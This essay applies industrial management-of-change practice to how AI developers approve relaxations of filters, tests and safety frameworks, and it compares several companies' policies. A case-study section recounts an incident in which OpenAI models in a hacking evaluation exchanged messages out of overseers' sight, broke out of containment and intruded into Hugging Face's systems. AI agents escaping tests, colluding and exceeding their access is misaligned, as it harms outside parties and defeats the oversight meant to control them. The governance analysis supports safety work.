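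A change that fails this screening gets a full evaluation against eight criteria. The company needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident in the report, or in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
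- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the method of evaluation used in the report's safety analysis

The first three items each contain two criteria. If the company answers no to all eight, it makes the change, keeps the written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary within two years.

The final criterion is particularly relevant to AI. An engineer who changes no equipment but adopts a more forgiving method for calculating its safety may still need the NRC's approval. An AI developer that replaces a hard test with an easier one does much the same thing, because the model's results look better even though it is no safer.

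For radiation doses, the guidance defines a "minimal" increase as no more than 10% of the gap between the dose currently calculated for an accident and the regulatory limit. Each change shrinks the gap, so the next allowed increase is smaller, but seven changes that each use the full 10% would still leave only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the original gap. A plant can therefore lose more than half its margin without asking the NRC, although the summaries would show the loss.

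The rule's main weakness is that the company also decides which changes need outside approval, so the approver has no chance to refuse a change that the company wrongly exempts. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. It obtained amendments for some related operating limits but judged that the new design as a whole did not need one. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found that tubes had been rubbing against each other. The plant never ran again, and Edison closed it in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency's inspectors had missed shortcomings in Edison's evaluation. A full review might not have found the vibration problem either, since it surprised the manufacturer too.

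No regulator licenses AI models this way, and no AI developer has a safety report that an outside body has approved as the baseline for later changes. A developer could still sort changes the same way. Its board, or a safety officer outside the product teams, would act in the NRC's place, and its safeguard specifications would serve as the safety report.

### Who may change a safety framework

AI developers' clearest approval rules cover changes to the framework itself. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Under it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust can comment on the wording but cannot veto it. The people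 who propose a change therefore cannot approve it alone, although the chief executive may also sit on the board.

Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, ranging from a complete rewrite to small corrections. Version 3.4 made five changes, one of which reduced the guaranteed readership of unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, and everyone with regular clearance still gets a version with minimal redactions. That reason is fair, but fewer colleagues can now notice a mistake in the full report. A board that approves a new version every month or so could easily overlook a change like this among the clarifications.

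*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February rewrite, points out that Anthropic has always been able to revise its policy. Board approval makes a revision slower and more deliberate, but the company can still go back on what it promised.

The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board may reverse them. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. They can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

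The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, has a section called "Framework change management", a term from the computer industry. The heads of preparedness and information security, the general counsel and the Safety Advisory Group are among those who may propose an update. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes the changes and its justifications within 30 days. Oversight is weaker than approval, because directors can question a change but this wording does not require OpenAI to wait for answers before making it.

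In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the rules for releases are the closest equivalent to a plant's approval step. A model that has reached one of the company's capability levels can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. If the model has reached a critical level, that decision must include a safety case, and material updates to the safety case go back for review. *The Frontier Safety Framework*, also from Google DeepMind, lists four versions of the framework published since May 2024. The latest, version 3.1 from April 2026, added a section on governance, according to the outside commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

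Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. A separate council on advanced AI brings together Google's senior managers and members of its parent company's board. A phrase like "appropriate governance function" lets a large company reorganise without rewriting its framework. It also makes a reorganisation more important, because it can change who performs the function without changing the text.

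### Who may change a filter or a test

Most relaxations of safeguards will not require changing a framework. For example, an engineer may propose raising the score at which a filter blocks a request, or a team may want to drop a slow test. The published rules give much less detail about who approves these changes than about who approves changes to a framework.

For models that could help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says its filters will be at least as robust as the first ones it built to prevent this. Many changes could loosen a filter and still meet that minimum, and Anthropic doesn't name an approver for each one in its policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, but it is unclear whether these include new filter settings.

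Risk reports provide a later check. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If a report describes a safeguard, the company commits either to follow that description or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. It also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Like the nuclear rule, this sets a written baseline and limits how far the company may depart from it. However, a nuclear operator must ask the NRC before going past the limit, while Anthropic's policy does not require anyone outside its management to approve an individual safeguard change.

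The report may also come late, because it covers Anthropic's models and activities only up to a cutoff as much as 30 days before publication. A filter loosened the day after the cutoff might not appear until the next report, about seven months later. The board and the Trust receive each report after management has approved it. They must approve it themselves only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk already created by others.

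Anthropic's original policy required its board to approve evaluations in advance. The company dropped this rule in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. That is a serious objection, since a board that meets every few months would either delay better tests or approve them without reading them. But changing a test can loosen a safeguard, and the people who run the tests now have more freedom to choose easier ones. The board could approve the requirements for a test, such as which harms it must cover and how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, and let specialists choose the questions.

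At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a deployment's safeguards are sufficient. After a significant change, the group reviews an existing model again if someone notices that its safeguards report no longer fits the deployment. When the change is a new filter setting, that person may be the engineer who proposed it.

One OpenAI rule is closer to the plants' procedure. For models that reach its High threshold, OpenAI requires a formal process to authorise, document, test and approve all modifications to systems, applications and infrastructure before deployment. More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure, and the company must be able to reverse a change. Read literally, the rule could cover changes to a misuse filter. But it appears among the controls against intruders and theft, so reviewers may look for security flaws and not check whether the model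 will now answer questions about viruses. Two engineers on the same team could also satisfy the requirement for more than one approver.

These rules send a change to a senior person when it is "noteworthy", "material" or "significant". In practice, a junior person often has to decide whether a change meets that description. The scheme below, which is invented, would remove some of that discretion.

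| Proposed change | Who approves it | Who must be consulted first |
|---|---|---|
| A filter for minor harms becomes weaker but still meets its specification | The product's safety lead | An engineer who did not build the change |
| A filter for severe harms becomes weaker but still meets its specification | A safety officer outside the product team | A specialist in that harm |
| A safeguard falls below its specification, or staff drop a required test | The chief executive, after notice to a board committee | The safety officer, whose written opinion goes to the committee |
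| The specification or the framework becomes weaker | The board | The safety officer and an outside expert |

Any approver could send a proposal up a level, but not down. The company would also need a few prohibitions, like the ban on wooden trailers. For example, it might forbid releasing a model to the public with every filter for biological weapons switched off.

### Speed, expertise and independence

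The people best able to judge a filter are often the ones who built it. A board member may not know what a false-positive rate is, and an outside expert may need weeks to learn how the system works. At Nypro, nobody with the right expertise had enough authority to object, and an independent reviewer without that expertise would have approved the bypass as readily as everyone else did. The scheme therefore requires consultation as well as approval, so that a specialist explains the danger and somebody with no stake in the launch decides whether to accept it.

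Slow approval can harm users. In the earlier invented example, moving a filter from setting A to setting B avoided 40,000 wrongful blocks a day. If approval takes two weeks, users face 560,000 avoidable blocks. If each block wastes a minute, they lose more than 9,000 hours. With the monitor on, the same delay stops between five and six harmful requests. Whether the delay is justified depends on how bad the harm would be, so a change to a scam-email filter should need only a quick decision by the safety lead.

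Nuclear plants can tolerate a slower process because they change slowly. A licence amendment often takes about a year, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. AI developers also face attackers who adapt within days. Developers should therefore be able to tighten a safeguard at once, on one person's authority, and review the decision afterwards. Going back to the old setting would then count as a loosening, which could discourage staff from tightening safeguards. To prevent this, the emergency approval could state when the old setting returns.

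OpenAI's rule against a filibuster has some merit. A company needs somebody who can make a decision, and an advisory group that could block every launch might become so cautious or political that leaders stopped appointing independent people to it. But the rule leaves the chief executive to decide alone, under more commercial pressure than almost anyone else in the company. A short pause would preserve the chief executive's power to decide and still provide a check on it. If the chief executive overrode the group to loosen a safeguard, and doing so could lead to severe harm, the board committee would have a few days to object before the change took effect. OpenAI's board can already reverse a decision afterwards, but the harm may have happened by then.

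Internal audit is another proposed way to make a company's checks more independent. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argued that each developer should have a team that is independent of senior management, reports directly to the board and assesses whether the company manages risk effectively. Such a team could also hear from whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledged that auditors add friction, that senior managers may capture them, and that they help only if they can recognise bad practice.

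Auditors should not approve changes themselves, because they would then have to audit their own decisions. They would instead sample past approvals and check whether the approver had the right information, enough time and a real chance to refuse. Anthropic already commissions a yearly third-party review, but it checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good, so it could miss that people had signed a form without reading it.

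An auditor who suspects that approvers have stopped reading proposals to relax safeguards could check how often they refuse one or attach a condition. If they have approved 300 in a row without doing either, the proposals may have been excellent, or the approvers may have stopped reading. To find out, the auditor could arrange with the board to submit a proposal with a serious flaw, such as a missing test result, and withdraw it before anyone acts on an approval.

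## Temporary changes and checks before restarting

An approver signs off on a plan, but the change may last longer than the approver expected, or the fitters may build something different from the drawing. Management of change addresses the first problem by requiring people to specify how long the change will last. The US rule addresses the second with a separate check, the pre-startup safety review.

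### Why the rule asks for a period

Suppose a clamp over a leaking pipe has a one in a thousand chance of failing each day. The chance that it fails is about 0.3% over a three-day weekend and 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%, over a year. The true yearly figure would probably be higher because clamps wear. If the approval form has no end date, it doesn't show whether the manager accepted the risk for a weekend or for a year. A period without failure is also weak evidence that a temporary fix is safe, since the bypass at Flixborough held for two months before it failed.

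OSHA's rule requires plants to address the "necessary time period for the change" but sets no maximum. The word "necessary" ties the period to the reason for the change. If the plant needs the clamp only until a new length of pipe arrives on Thursday, the approval should end soon afterward. The rule also requires written operating procedures for temporary operations, so the night shift should have instructions for running the plant with the clamp on.

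The variance procedure quoted in the Chemical Safety Board's bulletin also requires a stated duration for any planned departure from normal practice. The variance must be in writing so that everyone affected has the same understanding of what it allows. The supervisors at CONDEA Vista agreed on a "short" burst of steam. A form with a space for duration would have prompted somebody to write down how many minutes "short" meant.

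A variance for an AI test could be just as brief. In a hypothetical example, a team wants to switch off one model's hacking filter for one named test, because the filter would hide the model's full ability. The hazard is that the model could attack something outside the test. A monitor will watch every run, an engineer on duty can stop any of them, and the filter comes back on at 6 pm on Friday. The precautions and the period depend on each other, so if no engineer is available after Wednesday, the variance has to end then.

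### How temporary changes become permanent

Temporary changes often become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. The person who asked for the clamp moves on to other work, and removing it takes effort that brings no visible benefit. New operators learn to run the plant with the clamp in place. After a year, removing it may seem like a change that needs to be justified.

Plants also have a good reason to delay. OSHA originally proposed that employers correct faulty equipment before using it again. The oil company Amoco objected that shutdowns and startups are "inherently dangerous operations" and that plants are safer with fewer of them. OSHA accepted the argument, and the final rule also allows employers to correct faults "in a safe and timely manner" if they take the measures needed to operate safely until then. But "timely" sets no deadline, and a plant that postpones a repair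 until its next major shutdown may wait for years.

AI developers can rarely use this excuse, because switching a filter back on involves no dangerous restart. They can also make a permission expire automatically, unlike a clamp, which stays on until somebody removes it. But if the expiry ruins a week-long test an hour before it finishes, the team will ask for a month next time. Extensions should be quick to get, though somebody outside the team should grant them and record why the first period was too short. A second extension could require the same review as a permanent change, since by then the change is starting to look permanent.

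### What the pre-startup review checks

A pre-startup safety review takes place after the work is finished and before dangerous chemicals enter the process. Under OSHA's rule, it must confirm that the equipment matches its design specifications, that the safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate, and that everyone who will operate the process has completed their training. At a modified plant, it must also confirm that the change has met the management-of-change requirements.

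Any item that reviewers cannot confirm should block the restart. The federal rule does not specify who carries out the review or who can keep the plant shut. Section 7863 of the California Labor Code requires the reviews to include "knowledgeable operating employees". These employees are the most likely to notice that a valve is out of reach or that the instructions describe the old pump.

CSB's digest of startup and shutdown accidents recommends a similar block on opening equipment. If workers cannot verify that a vessel has lost its pressure, they should stop until more senior managers have reviewed the job. Lack of evidence that the vessel is safe is enough reason to stop, even without proof that it is dangerous.

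The digest cites an industry estimate that accidents happen five times more often during startup than during normal operation. During startup, staff carry out unfamiliar steps, often with recently altered equipment. In August 2008, for example, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in West Virginia, killing two people. The plant was restarting a unit after a long shutdown in which it had replaced the vessel and upgraded the computer control system. CSB found that Bayer had not applied its standard pre-startup review to the control system project. Nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, and the operators had too little training on the new system.

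OSHA's rule requires this review only for new plants and for modifications that alter the safety information, so a change to a procedure alone may not trigger it. An AI developer that copied the rule would miss many cases where safeguards are relaxed. It would do better to check before any restart after a safeguard has changed or failed.

### The explosion at Williams Geismar

The Williams plant at Geismar, Louisiana, makes ethylene and propylene, which go into plastics. One of its distillation columns got its heat from two reboilers, large steel vessels in which hot water flows through tubes and boils the liquid around them. In the original design, both reboilers ran all the time and had an open path to a pressure relief valve on top of the column.

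The reboiler tubes gradually fouled, and cleaning them meant stopping the column. In 2000 managers approved $270,000 for valves on six heat exchangers, including the two reboilers. One reboiler could then run while the other was on standby. But closing the new valves cut the standby reboiler off from the relief valve. If somebody heated liquid inside it, the pressure could not escape. CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) explains how the plant missed this danger for 12 years.

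Williams installed the valves during a shutdown that ended on 20 February 2001. The pre-startup review was supposed to confirm that the change had been through management of change, but staff carried it out on 1 February and did not begin the management-of-change review until 2 March. Managers approved the management-of-change review on 6 April.

Reviewers left some of the pre-startup form's 21 questions unanswered, including those about hazard analysis, operator training and whether the path to the relief valves was open. Managers approved the form anyway, although any one of these blanks should have kept the unit shut down. In the later management-of-change review, six departments worked through a checklist and decided that the valves did not have to be locked open and that the existing procedures were adequate. The applicable procedure was a general one for every reboiler on the site,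 and it had the positions of the water and the process liquid reversed.

Doing the reviews on time might not have been enough. A full hazard study in 2001 predicted only a minor upset if somebody closed the new valves by mistake. A prompt review by people with the same understanding could easily have reached the same conclusion.

The team doing the next hazard study, in 2006, did find the danger and recommended that Williams consider locking open at least one valve on each reboiler. Williams marked this as complete in January 2010, but staff had sealed open a valve only on the running reboiler. They may have misunderstood the recommendation, because keeping a standby reboiler open to the process would have been unusual. The leader of the study had wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at once.

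Fitting the seal was itself a change, but nobody held a management-of-change or pre-startup review for it. Either could have shown that the second reboiler had no seal. In 2008 an outside engineer warned Williams by email that the reboilers lacked protection, and the company relied on its existing plan to seal both. The 2011 hazard study team did not check the valves. It relied on the tracking system, which marked the work "complete", listed the seals on both reboilers as existing safeguards, and rated a dangerous rise in pressure "improbable". In 2012 a staff member saw that the plant's list called for a seal only on the running reboiler, and added a note to the drawing to match.

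By 13 June 2013, one reboiler had been on standby for 16 months. Liquid propane had got into it, but staff believed it held nitrogen, and it had no gauge that would have shown the mistake. That morning a supervisor was looking into a drop in hot water flow and probably opened the water valves on the standby reboiler. About three minutes later the reboiler exploded. The supervisor and an operator died, and 167 people reported injuries.

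Standby was temporary but typically lasted a couple of years. A time limit could have required monthly checks of the reboiler's contents, or metal plates to close it off completely if standby ran long. The CSB's digest recommends monitoring the pressure and temperature of equipment on standby.

After the explosion, Williams fitted a relief valve to each reboiler. Engineers following industry guidance assume that a relief valve fails about one time in 100 when needed, and that a seal fails one time in 10 because it depends on people using it correctly. AI developers have a similar choice between a filter that switches itself back on and a reminder for an engineer to do it. In both cases, the restart check should include sending the filter a set of harmful requests and counting how many get through, even if the log lists the filter as on.

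### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the reduced safeguards used in the test.

The tests ran without the filters that block hacking in OpenAI's products, the products' standing instructions, or the second model that can review risky actions. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

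The need to measure the models' full ability was a technical basis for removing the filters. That reason doesn't apply to the monitors, because reading a model's reasoning doesn't make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI had never extended the monitors to this work, so nobody had switched them off. A variance that covered only the filters could have missed the lack of monitoring, so the form should list every safeguard the model would have in normal use and give a reason for each one missing from the test.

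The first warning came in late May, when a team inside OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, as well as cases of unauthorised internet access. OpenAI's technical report says a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity took down a shared internal service. OpenAI repaired the service over the next two days and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet know that the agents had improvised a way to exchange messages, or understand how much that mattered.

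On 8 July agents reached the internet again, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, when an alert about its own network led it to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Outsiders can't easily tell why staff thought it safe to resume. METR and Redwood Research did an independent review, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day of the restart. A commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complains that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning.

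### What the procedure would have asked

A time-limited approval and a restart check would have raised questions on at least four occasions.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What the procedure would have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. | Which approvals assume that agents cannot do this, and are they still valid? |
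| 27 June | Responders had traced suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation. | Is the run still within the terms of its approval? If not, who has agreed to let it continue? |
| 5–6 July | Responders had found that agents had taken control of a shared service. | Has anyone seen this behaviour before, and could the agents do the same thing another way? |
| 7 July | The repair was finished, but the monitors still did not cover the evaluations. | Which safeguards are missing, who will watch the runs, and when does permission to run them end? |

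The question for late May would have been the hardest to get anyone to ask. OpenAI was training models when the sighting came, and the team that made it may not have known about any approval for hacking tests. An approval can lapse when one of its assumptions fails, but only if someone who knows the assumptions hears about the failure. Giving all research staff access to a list of current variances would make that more likely.

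The 27 June alert was a clearer opportunity, because responders already knew which evaluation was involved. If the approval had depended on the agents staying inside the test, the run would have had to stop until somebody approved it again, and the on-call staff would not have needed to judge how serious the activity was.

A restart check on 7 July that covered only the repair would probably have passed. Three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed the day before, so the repaired service appeared to be working. The agents later got out through software flaws that OpenAI did not know about and so could not have put on a checklist. A better check would also have covered the models. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and the repair did not change what the model had learned. Asking whether anyone had seen this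 behaviour before might have alerted the people making the decision to the May sighting.

An end date alone would not have helped much. The break-in at Hugging Face was over within a week of the restart, so even a two-week approval would not yet have expired. A time limit on each attempt might have helped more. OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to test the limits of their environment and join the exchange of messages. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Stopping work on those tasks sooner would have removed much of the pressure to cheat, though OpenAI would have learned less about what its models could do with plenty of time.

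### What monitoring would have caught

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It also says that, when it reviewed past runs, it used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the current system benefits from the same work, the estimate may overstate how well the monitoring available to OpenAI in July would have performed.

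A day would have been enough time to stop the runs, but only if somebody had acted on the alert. Staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. The default that day was to continue unless somebody made a case for stopping. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule reverses that default for the most serious alerts.

In a separate test after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they had ChatGPT's standing instructions and the software that normally surrounds the model. This doesn't show that every hacking test should use the instructions and software, because they might also make a model less willing to hack within the test, which would hide its full ability. A reviewer could ask for a small trial with and without them. If the scores are nearly the same, the team has no technical basis for leaving them out.

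### Who may stop or restart a test

OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff who receive the most serious alerts can end the experiment themselves. The company is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds, for example overnight.

It has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but its technical report does not name an approver. The approver should be from outside the team whose test has stopped. They should also see every earlier warning about the same models, including warnings from people not involved in the repair.

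OpenAI's process for restarting research after the incident was closer to a plant's pre-startup review. Each type of work had to meet its own conditions on isolation, network access, monitoring and review, and even lower-risk hacking tests did not get automatic clearance. After the company paused training that August, some work resumed slowly under the new controls.

OpenAI later planned to assess outside testers' requests for internet access as well. The UK AI Security Institute's tests in July show why such requests need attention. An approval could list the sites the test needs, require a monitor that can block an agent's actions, and expire when the test ends.

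## The written justification and what outsiders can check

Anyone who restarts a test or extends a temporary approval depends on what other people wrote down. At Williams Geismar, a hazard study team trusted the word "complete" beside a recommendation, although staff had sealed a valve on only one of the two reboilers. A change record, the file that holds a change's description, reasons, hazard review, approval, time limit and closure, should make that kind of mistake less likely. Colleagues need the whole file, but outsiders usually see only the justification that a company chooses to publish.

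### What a change record must hold

A good test of a written justification is whether a competent stranger could read it two years later, with nobody left to ask, and work out what the approvers knew and what would have changed their minds. The table applies this test to the earlier hypothetical example, in which a developer moves a filter from setting A to setting B.

| Part of the record | An entry that looks complete | An entry a later reader can use |
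|---|---|---|
| Description | "Filter tuned." | The old and new settings, the products and languages affected, the time of the change and the way to reverse it |
| Technical basis | "Too many false alarms." | Wrongful blocks fall from about 50,000 a day to 10,000, with the test, its date and the requests it used |
| Hazard review | "The monitor covers this." | The filter misses six harmful requests a day instead of two. The monitor catches 90% of those. A list shows which other safeguards were off that day. |
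| Approval | "Approved." | Who approved the change, what they had read, who objected and what answer they got |
| Time limit | "Ongoing." | The end date, and the model capabilities at which the approval lapses |
| Closure | "Done." | The result of a test on the running filter, and the name of the person who ran it |

The entries in the middle column may all be true, but they give conclusions without the facts behind them. If the monitor later stops covering half of the traffic, a reader who has the 90% figure can see that the approval depended on it and no longer holds, but "The monitor covers this" doesn't give a reader enough information to tell.

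Objections are the easiest part of a written justification to leave out. One engineer at the Flixborough meeting was seriously worried about restarting. A form with a space for objections might have led the engineer to state that worry, and somebody would then have had to answer it in writing.

AI developers already promise some of this. For models that reach its High threshold, OpenAI calls for comprehensive records of changes to its systems. It also says it will document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Anthropic (2026) aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. Such a log could show when an engineer changed a filter, but it would include the reason only if the engineer had written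 it down.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Two published relaxations of safeguards show how much of a decision outsiders can reconstruct. The better known is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

That promise had already changed once. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how safety frameworks change, quotes the successive versions. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' abilities outran its safety procedures. From October 2024, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, and senior staff could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. It still promised to pause training in some circumstances until its security was good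 enough, but Version 3.0 removed that promise too.

Anthropic justified the revision as a response to a collective action problem. The overall danger depends on what all the leading developers do, but the old policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

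In its announcement, Anthropic added that its capability thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls its highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it would easily comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

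The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds regular risk reports and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that can dramatically speed up research. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses that lead. If all its rivals at that level have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own measures match theirs.

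In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. In November 2026 it announced a pause in general releases, which shows that it may pause even without a binding promise. It can also end such a pause whenever it likes.

### What critics made of it

Williams and Freund give a detailed outside assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The views are their own, not GovAI's. Their first reaction was "rather negative". They thought that, without the promise, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They did not expect the same effect from a report that admits to a high risk but defends the release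 anyway.

Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would copy the loosening without the new reports. They argued that if the underlying problem is, as Anthropic claimed, that developers can't act safely alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it had.

Other critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its promise was binding. A footnote in the old policy contained an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think many people missed this and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Some people still argue that the old promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

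After studying the policy more closely, Williams and Freund became more positive, particularly because they thought the new risk reports and safety goals were valuable and helped compensate for the lost promise. They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which in its own view would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why and add other measures. They preferred the third option, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its commitments about future ones.

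Management of change suggests another option they don't discuss. Anthropic could have suspended the promise for a year and required its board to justify each extension anew. If rivals improved or governments acted, the promise would have returned by default. Under version 3.0, somebody has to propose bringing it back.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The other loosening is the clause that OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on these conditions:

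- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim

Under these conditions, OpenAI could not use the clause in secret or on the basis of a rumour about a rival. But they leave open how OpenAI would measure the overall risk, and whether it would acknowledge the adjustment before making it or some time afterwards.

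Rivals also matter in OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The framework does not repeat the three conditions for this assessment. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a release decision without anyone formally using the clause.

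### The five matters applied

The US plant rule requires an employer to address five matters before a change. Neither company had to follow it, but comparing the published texts with the rule shows what an outside reader can find in them.

| Matter | Anthropic's version 3.0 | OpenAI's clause about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | An argument about competition, unclear test results and a report that one level of security is out of reach | A rival's release, once OpenAI has confirmed it |
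| Effect on safety | An argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe, with no estimate of either risk | OpenAI must assess the overall risk, by a method it does not state |
| Changes to operating procedures | Risk reports, public goals and wider channels for reporting violations | None stated |
| Time period | Permanent | None stated, and no duty to restore the safeguard if the rival improves |
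| Authorisation | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or a designee, as for other decisions |

Anthropic does best on procedures. When it rewrote the policy, it also revised its process for staff to report violations and said who would write, review and approve the new risk reports. Nypro's managers made no comparable preparations for running their plant with the bypass.

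The technical basis is weaker. RAND's judgement concerns SL5, the highest of its five security levels. According to Williams and Freund, the demanding standard that Anthropic moved from its commitments to its industry recommendations was SL4, one level lower. Anthropic offered the RAND report only as an illustration, and SL4 may well be too hard for one company too, but the quotation does not show that. Unclear test results are a good reason to rewrite a threshold that nobody can apply, but they do not show that a more capable model would be safe to release.

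OpenAI's clause is harder to judge because it only permits a future change. OpenAI could fill most of the gaps when it first used the clause, with a record that identifies the rival's model, the evidence about that model's safeguards, the new setting and the date the old one returns.

### Whether a rival's conduct can be a technical basis

A refinery cannot justify removing a relief valve by pointing out that the refinery next door has none, because an explosion at one would add to the harm of an explosion at the other. A person refused by one AI model can try another, so this reasoning applies only partly to AI misuse.

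Suppose 100 people a year ask a developer's model for help with a serious attack, and its filter stops 98 of them. Of those 98, 60% get the help from a rival's unprotected model instead. About 61 people get help in all, two from the developer's model and 59 from the rival's. Suppose the developer then weakens its filter so that it stops only 90. Ten people get help from the developer's model and 54 from the rival's, or 64 in all. The weaker filter lets eight more people through, but only about three more get help, because the other five would have got it from the rival anyway.

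The increase in successful attackers is the number of extra people let through multiplied by the share who would have failed elsewhere, here 8 × 0.4, or 3.2. The developer needs evidence about that share. If the rival's model is weaker, expensive or hard to get, most people might fail with it, and the rival's conduct would then be a poor excuse for relaxing the filter. The increase is zero only if everyone the filter stops would succeed with the rival's model.

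This reasoning doesn't work for accidents that begin inside a developer's own systems. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident each year and a more careful developer has a 0.1% chance. If the careful developer relaxes its safeguards until its own chance is 0.5%, that is still half the rival's, but the chance that at least one of them has an accident rises from about 1.1% to about 1.5%. The careful developer would meet the condition in OpenAI's clause about staying more protective than its rival but would probably fail the one about overall risk, so the condition about overall risk is more important.

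The clause could also contribute to a slow decline in safeguards across the industry. If every developer may lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, that developer sets the level for all of them, which is close to what Anthropic says it fears. According to Zhu, Google DeepMind has had a similar provision since version 3.0 of its framework. Each adjustment might look like a small change from the last, as each new crude oil did at Richmond.

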